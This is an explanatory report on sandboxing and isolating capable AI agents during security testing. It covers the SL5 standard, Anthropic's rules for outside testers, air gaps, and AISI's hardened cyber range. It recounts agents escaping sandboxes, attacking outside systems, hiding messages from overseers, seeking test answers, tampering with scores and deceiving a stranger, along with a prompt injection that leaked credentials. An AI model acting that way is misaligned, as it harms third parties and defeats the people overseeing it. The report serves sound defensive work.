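No developer's ordinary cloud contract comes close to meeting level 5, and current work aims to make that level achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They argue that AI data centres need a standard that fits their uses, keeps researchers productive and can change over time. The standard has 43 controls and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security measures. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers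 have to plan these years ahead to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said the aim was to make level 5 available to US developers within three years. Each developer would still decide whether to pay for it.

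RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about timing and argues that developers could build a level 5 facility today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It also uses mathematical methods to verify critical components. But the design is for running trained models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. Research clusters, where many people change the software every day, would probably be much harder to secure, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment.

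The US government has also begun working on standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends basic measures. The programme for NIST's July workshop (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 requirements, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

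All this work began as an effort to prevent the theft of model weights. The SL5 standard also treats a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, and many of its controls would restrict both agents and spies. However, a high security level for the weights is little evidence that an agent is contained if its sandbox is allowed to contact outside websites, because the agent could do damage elsewhere while the weights stayed safe.

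### The developer's model in the customer's sandbox

Some companies divide the work so that the AI developer hosts the model and the customer hosts the sandbox. Red Hat, which sells software for running such systems, distinguishes three ways to sandbox an agent:

- The whole agent runs inside one sandbox. Red Hat recommends this for developers' laptops, where the host has passwords that the agent should never see.
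- A platform runs the agent's control loop and sends each command to a disposable sandbox elsewhere, which may belong to the customer.
- The agent runs on the company's own systems with full access to passwords and services, and only the code that it writes goes to a sandbox. Red Hat considers this acceptable as a starting point, because the agent itself remains exposed.

Anthropic's hosted agents can work in the second way. In Red Hat's demonstration, a program on the customer's side regularly checks Anthropic's service for tasks. The program starts a fresh sandbox for each session, gives it a key that is valid only for that environment, and destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The customer decides which destinations the sandbox may contact, and the customer's general key for Anthropic's services never enters the sandbox.

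This arrangement lets the customer control what an agent can connect to, but it does less to protect confidentiality. Red Hat says that the agent's code, files and network traffic never leave the customer's infrastructure. However, the model runs at Anthropic and needs the results of its commands to continue working, so Anthropic's systems receive whatever the agent reads. A customer that cannot accept this has to host the model as well. Red Hat tested that option with smaller open models and made no outside calls.

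The customer also has to trust the instructions that the developer's service sends. An attacker who took over that service could send commands to every customer's sandbox, and the damage would depend on what each customer had allowed its sandbox to reach. The developer also depends on the customer's skill. Modal's customer had a working sandbox but left it open to everyone. Red Hat describes its own versions as early validations that it does not yet ship as products.

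### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Outside testers pose a particular risk because they handle unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies. The attacker planted hidden instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox that caused it to reveal its stored credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

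The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that its own systems were never compromised. The vendor's sandbox may have been good at keeping agents in, but it also held valuable keys and processed text from strangers.

Anthropic concedes that the company-wide security effort it began in April 2026 overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The effort moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It resumed them once it had a set of practices for testers, which it published on August 31.

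Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. They apply in full wherever a partner runs hacking-related tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, are exempt. The practices are as follows:

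- By default, each test runs in a hardened sandbox that can contact only the model's own interface, whose keys stay outside. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.
- Before the test, the model under evaluation looks for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then actually tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because a test may involve thousands of runs, the tester should ideally spend a long time on this step.
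- The tester confirms that each task can be solved in principle.
- Every prompt states what is in scope and what is not, including targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. The tester phrases these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- During the test, a monitor that knows the scope continuously checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be another model or a set of rules. If a run goes out of scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

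Almost every item is meant to prevent a failure from that summer. The rule about phrasing is easy to follow and sensible, given how Claude reasoned after Anthropic told it in prompts that it was offline. Proving that a task has a solution is harder when the task uses real software, as in ExploitGym.

The escape rehearsal is the most demanding requirement. It tests the actual sandbox against the actual model, which no cloud company's certificate can do. But a model's failure to escape is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's agents escaped over many runs and with one another's help. A small testing company may not be able to afford a rehearsal on that scale.

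Anthropic asks testers to commit to these practices but does not describe how it will check compliance. It can presumably refuse to give an unreleased model to a tester that won't agree, but it has less leverage over a partner that already has the model. Some partners use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for work other than testing, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing the practices that will apply to them.

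## Do capable agents need to be tested on isolated premises?

Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow a test sandbox one outside connection, to the model's own interface. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, several security specialists wanted developers to test the most capable models behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside world. Others argued that tests were already too artificial and needed more internet access, under supervision. The debate is hard to follow because people use "isolated" and "offline" for three different arrangements.

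### Three ways to cut off a test

In an offline cloud sandbox, the agent's commands run on a rented virtual machine, and a network rule blocks every outgoing connection. The harness runs elsewhere, sends commands to the machine and reads the results. The machine is still part of the cloud operator's network, and anyone with the right permissions can change the rule through the control plane.

An interface-only sandbox also contains the harness, so it needs one outbound connection, to the model. This setup is Anthropic's default for testers. A proxy has to ensure that the connection carries only traffic between the harness and the model.

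At an air-gapped site, the model weights, the harness and the targets are all on machines with no outside connection. This is a form of on-premise testing, but a company's on-premise machines can also be online.

| | Offline cloud sandbox | Interface-only sandbox | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Rented virtual machines | Rented or owned machines | AI chips to run the model, plus machines for the targets |
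| Staff | People who can write and check network rules | The same, plus someone to run the proxy | Trusted people on site for the machines, the deliveries and the monitoring |
| Software supply | Installed beforehand or from an internal mirror | Installed beforehand or from an internal mirror | Checked, then carried in |
| Getting results out | Over the network | Over the network | Carried out or sent through a one-way link, after review |
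| What stays connected | The control plane and the harness | The model's interface, and the control plane if the machines are rented | Nothing, as long as staff keep it that way |

The air-gapped site is much more demanding than the other two. A model with terabytes of weights needs at least one large server, and probably several, just to run. A test with hundreds of simultaneous runs needs many more. If the monitor is also an AI model, its weights have to be inside too, on separate chips. Without an outgoing link, an alert can't reach an engineer at home, so somebody may have to stay in the building while the agents are running.

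Staff also have to guess which software the agents will need, check it, and bring it in. Forgetting a package can be dangerous, because several of the 2026 incidents began when an agent went looking for something it needed but didn't have. Security updates come in by the same slow route, so an air gap can weaken the boundaries inside the site even as it strengthens the outer one. In Trail of Bits' experiment, an agent escaped from a virtual machine through known flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that computer.

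Getting results out is also awkward, because the transcripts of a hacking test may contain working attacks, or instructions that could mislead another model that reads them later. A data diode can send logs out without letting anything in, but somebody still has to decide what may leave.

### A remote model rules out an air gap

At each step, the harness sends the model a record of the agent's work so far, and the model's reply contains the next command. If the model runs in its developer's data centre, this exchange crosses a network hundreds or thousands of times in one test. A sandbox that relies on this exchange may be well protected, but it is not air-gapped, because it has a permanent two-way connection.

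The difference matters in practice because an interface usually does more than answer questions. Files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's interface because it also accepts uploads. A tester has to find each extra function and block it. Still, a connection that carries only text to and from one model is fairly easy to watch. No agent escaped through such a connection in the 2026 tests whose details are public.

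An outside tester who wants an air gap therefore needs the weights in its own building. Developers have good reason to refuse, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model indefinitely without safeguards, and a small testing company would become a target for people trying to steal them. Testers also have little bargaining power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single interface with a usage cap, and that some who used to get weeks with a model now get days. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Companies that limit access this tightly are unlikely to hand over the weights.

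The developer could instead build the isolated site and invite testers in, much as OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research read transcripts at its offices. The weights would stay with the developer, but the test would be less independent because the developer would control the machines, the logs and the timetable. Encrypted hardware might one day let testers run a model that they can't copy. Currently, though, its makers generally don't promise that it withstands someone with physical access, which the testers would have.

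Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that Hugging Face kept the attackers' data in-house when it investigated the July attack by running one of these models on infrastructure it controlled. According to the news site The Decoder, open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates an attack on a small company. Outsiders can therefore run air-gapped tests today, but only on models somewhat less capable than the best.

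### The case for an air gap

The argument for isolation starts from how OpenAI's agents got out. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents found unknown flaws in the service it had provided instead. The experts interviewed in Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* concluded that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models that are best at hacking. (WWT, the technology company that republished the piece, offers facilities for testing advanced models.) Firewalls, proxies and mirrors are all software, so an agent that can find new flaws in software can attack them. Physically disconnecting the test machines from outside networks removes this way out.

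TechCrunch collected similar views in August, in an article that Red Sky Alliance reprinted as *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* Stella Biderman, who directs the research non-profit EleutherAI, said that companies building such models should do it "on an air-gapped network". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, wanted no path from the sandbox to the internet or to other sensitive systems. Ceylan said that when the safeguards are off, testers should act as if they were putting the world's most capable hacker in the sandbox.

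Ceylan's advice is more modest than Biderman's, because a company can remove network routes without moving the model into a sealed building. It also addresses the danger that agents behind an air gap can still reach anything else of value on the isolated site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's.

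Other security specialists blamed the way the sandbox was built. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*. Jake Williams, who investigates security breaches, said that what one person calls an escaped model, another calls a badly built sandbox. Their diagnosis is fair but of limited use for planning a test, because any sandbox that fails looks badly built afterwards, and the operator has to judge beforehand whether it is good enough for the model being tested.

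### The hardened network

A result AISI published in December 2026 makes this judgement harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its most difficult cyber range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had separate zones for the main business, the administrators and the researchers, protected traffic between machines, and automatic defences on the machines themselves. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for models to find.

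Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it might have done better with more time or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

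The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was watching for intruders, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search through.

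A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. AISI compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will separately test agents starting outside the network and agents starting inside it.

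This extra access makes the result weaker evidence about criminals who attack a company from the internet. It matters less for containment, because an agent that breaks out of its sandbox usually starts with a foothold inside somebody's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Zero Energy suggests that ordinary good practice in that network would not stop the newest models for long if nobody were watching. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, never solved the range, so current models could probably do more after a breakout than the summer's incidents showed.

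The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A median of 15 hours is long enough for a monitor to detect and end the run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring for that purpose. But monitors can be slow, as OpenAI's were in July.

Irregular's earlier and more reassuring report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded in September that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both results may be right, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and AISI's router made its task easier. AISI believes its result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

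The router also shows that a checked configuration can still contain mistakes. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with outside experts, and the network still gave the agents access that nobody had intended. This mistake only made the test easier, but the same kind of mistake at the outer boundary could have let the agents out.

### Does realism need the internet?

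Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some specialists are considering whether to put the sandboxes in which they test AI models online. Security companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malicious software they study can't harm anyone. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that to measure what a model can do, testers must get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet.

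The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular has an interest in the matter because its own mistakes had left some tests online. Lahav's argument is still good. Real attackers use the internet, and a developer that underestimates its model may release it with safeguards that are too weak, which could do more damage than a poorly contained test.

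How much realism a test loses by being sealed depends on what the agents would use the internet for. AISI opened its July tests to the internet so that agents could download tools, but testers can supply tools from a stored collection, along with copies of manuals and reports of known flaws. Zero Energy had no internet access at any point, according to Thesis9, but still revealed a kind of original security research that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

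Internet access can also make test results less accurate. An agent that can search the web may find a task's solution, or details of how the testers will score it, and its score is then a poor measure of its hacking skill. OpenAI's agents searched for such information in July.

A sealed test is worse at showing how a model deals with outside people and systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used leaked passwords, other companies' services and public websites to reach their target. Mythos 5 had contact with a real stranger, which is how AISI learned that it would deceive one over a long period. A sealed copy of a company network would probably have revealed neither behaviour. But nobody had planned these discoveries, and the people affected had not agreed to take part. Using simulated strangers to look for the same behaviour would be fairer, though a model may treat them differently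 if it recognises that they are simulated.

Testers also have a financial reason to use the open internet. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a testing company that has been asked to build a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company replied that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper for the tester, but it would put strangers at risk without their knowledge.

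### Cost and delay

Biderman and Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, both told TechCrunch that companies know how to build safer test environments. They think companies hold back because these environments are expensive and cumbersome, and because companies have little reason to pay for them until something goes wrong.

The alternative is cheap. Based on AISI's figures, twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000. The price is low partly because OpenAI can spread the cost of its chips over all its customers. An air-gapped site needs its own chips, which sit idle between tests unless the owner has other air-gapped work for them. A small testing company probably couldn't afford that. A developer that already has large data centres could set some machines aside, and the inconvenience to its researchers might matter more than the expense.

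Delay hurts outside testers most. If they have a few days with a model, they can't spend them moving equipment and software into a sealed building. Requiring an air gap for every serious test could therefore leave most of the testing to the developers, which is probably the best practical objection to such a rule.

But haste is also a reason to want stronger isolation. A person familiar with Irregular's work told TechCrunch that more capable models need more complex tests, often done quickly and on a larger scale, which leaves more room for mistakes. If a hurried engineer writes a bad network rule in an air-gapped building, the rule can't open a path to the internet.

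### Which measures would have stopped the 2026 incidents?

There are two similar cases besides those of OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. A Meta model reached real systems from an environment that Irregular had misconfigured. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a leak in a sandbox run by Frontier Security to get online and read information on GitHub. In *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, Morris treats all five as failures of boundaries that researchers expected to hold. That description doesn't quite fit the AISI case, because AISI had not restricted internet access.

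| Incident | Would a checked configuration have prevented it? | Would an air gap have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably not, since the mirror had flaws that nobody knew about | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over a research cluster | Perhaps, if the check had found the unpatched kernel and the leftover secrets | Only if the cluster was outside the gap |
| Claude models attack real organisations | Yes, if the check covered every machine and credential | Yes |
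| A Meta model reaches real systems | Probably, since a misconfiguration opened the path | Yes |
| Kimi K3 reaches GitHub | Probably, though little is public about the leak | Yes |
| AISI's agents target real people | No, because the access was intentional | Yes, but so would an ordinary rule against internet access |

An air gap does better in this table, but a cheaper measure would probably have been enough for most of the incidents. The exceptions are OpenAI's two incidents, which were also the most serious intrusions. Testers concerned only with how often tests fail would spend money on checking, but those worried about the worst case have more reason to want an air gap.

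Whether a check would have caught Irregular's mistake depends on the kind of check. Yoon told TechCrunch that an outside auditor would certainly have found it, and that even a checklist meeting would have been enough. However, the person familiar with Irregular's work said the company already reviewed its environments continuously and consulted outside parties. If so, the reviews missed the open paths, which is a reason to test actual connections as well as read the settings.

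Anthropic reviewed recent tests on its own systems and, among those run inside its standard sandbox software, found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Mistakes therefore seem to be common even at a company that is looking for them. They do less harm when there is a second barrier, and Anthropic admits that the tests behind its July disclosures relied mostly on one.

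Neither measure addresses everything that went wrong. At an air-gapped site, agents could still use a shared service as a message board, tamper with their scores or take over the machines around them. Staff could also carry something harmful out with the results. Chan, in the Axios article, welcomes tighter sandboxes but doubts that people can build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. Babcock and colleagues reached a similar view of air gaps in 2017.

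Isolating only the tests would also leave out training. OpenAI's agents set up their first message board during training runs, months before the attack on Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before its release. Isolating all training that involves tool use would take much more work than isolating a few weeks of hacking tests.

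### Between a firewall rule and a sealed building

One option between these extremes is to simulate internet services inside the sandbox, such as a package registry, a code-sharing site, or a mailbox whose owner is played by another model. An agent that attacks one of these reveals the same willingness without hurting anybody. Good simulations take work to build, and the agent may infer from gaps in them that it is being tested. This matters a great deal when the tester wants to know how the agent would treat real people, but little when the tester wants to measure skill, since an agent trying to win has reason to use its skill either way.

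Another option is to nest one sandbox inside another, as Anthropic recommends for escape rehearsals. This works best if the layers are of different kinds, because otherwise one flaw can open both. Nesting fails if a service that the inner sandbox uses has its own route past the outer one, as OpenAI's mirror did in July. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal and says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

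Testers can also decide on internet access test by test. AISI used to grant it by default in hacking tests and now requires staff to justify it each time. It is also building finer network controls into its ranges, so that agents can have some of the access that makes a test realistic without having full access. Deciding case by case seems a better answer to Lahav than a general rule for or against access, because testers who have to name the destinations an agent needs will often find that a stored copy would do. The approach depends on someone refusing weak requests, though, and a busy team may come to approve requests as routinely as Claude Code's users did.

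These options suit most hacking tests, but an air gap is worth the trouble for a smaller group. The strongest candidates are a developer's own tests of an unreleased model, with the safeguards off, on tasks that reward finding new flaws. The developer already has the weights, so it avoids the hardest obstacle for outside testers, which is getting them.

### What the law asks for

The closest legal duty is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. According to The Next Web, it requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The cybersecurity duty doesn't require a particular technique. A regulator might decide that only a sealed site was adequate for some tests, but a developer could equally argue that a well-checked sandbox was enough.

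Enforcement is also uncertain. As of late August, no European authority had publicly said it had been told of any of the summer's incidents, and it was unclear whether they met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The enforcement unit had roughly 36 people.

In August, the US government was considering a voluntary scheme to assess the security risks of powerful models 30 days before their release. According to TechCrunch, the scheme would not address incidents during testing, because those happen earlier. Yoon wants rules that cover training and testing inside the companies, and argues that without them, competition rewards companies that cut corners.

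AISI's official sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test and don't prescribe one level of isolation. AISI also advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. The most specific requirements are private, such as Anthropic's rules for its testers, and even those allow a connection to a remote model.

### Agents that nobody can disconnect

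Most agents work for ordinary customers, who use them because they can reach mailboxes, code and databases, so an air gap would make them useless. If a developer releases a model after testing it in isolation, the model will be online within weeks or months. Isolation therefore only postpones its first contact with the internet.

The delay is still useful. It lets a developer learn what a model can do and prepare suitable safeguards before strangers are exposed to it. Released models also work under different conditions from models being tested. Their classifiers are running, their tasks seldom involve attacking anything, and their budgets are usually smaller. OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which suggests that these differences are large. It can therefore be consistent to apply a stricter rule to tests than to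 products.

A developer can't treat an air gap as a substitute for better network controls, because its customers will depend on those controls every day. If an agent can defeat the best available proxy in a test, isolating the test site won't protect customers who use that proxy. Other organisations' defences matter too. Zorz reports that after the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

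Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests but is still monitored. Their work falls between testing and ordinary use, because they need the model to find flaws in working systems, often on networks they can't disconnect from the internet. Since the agent has a product's network connections along with some of a test model's freedom, it has to be contained by narrow permissions and a monitor that can stop it before it does harm.
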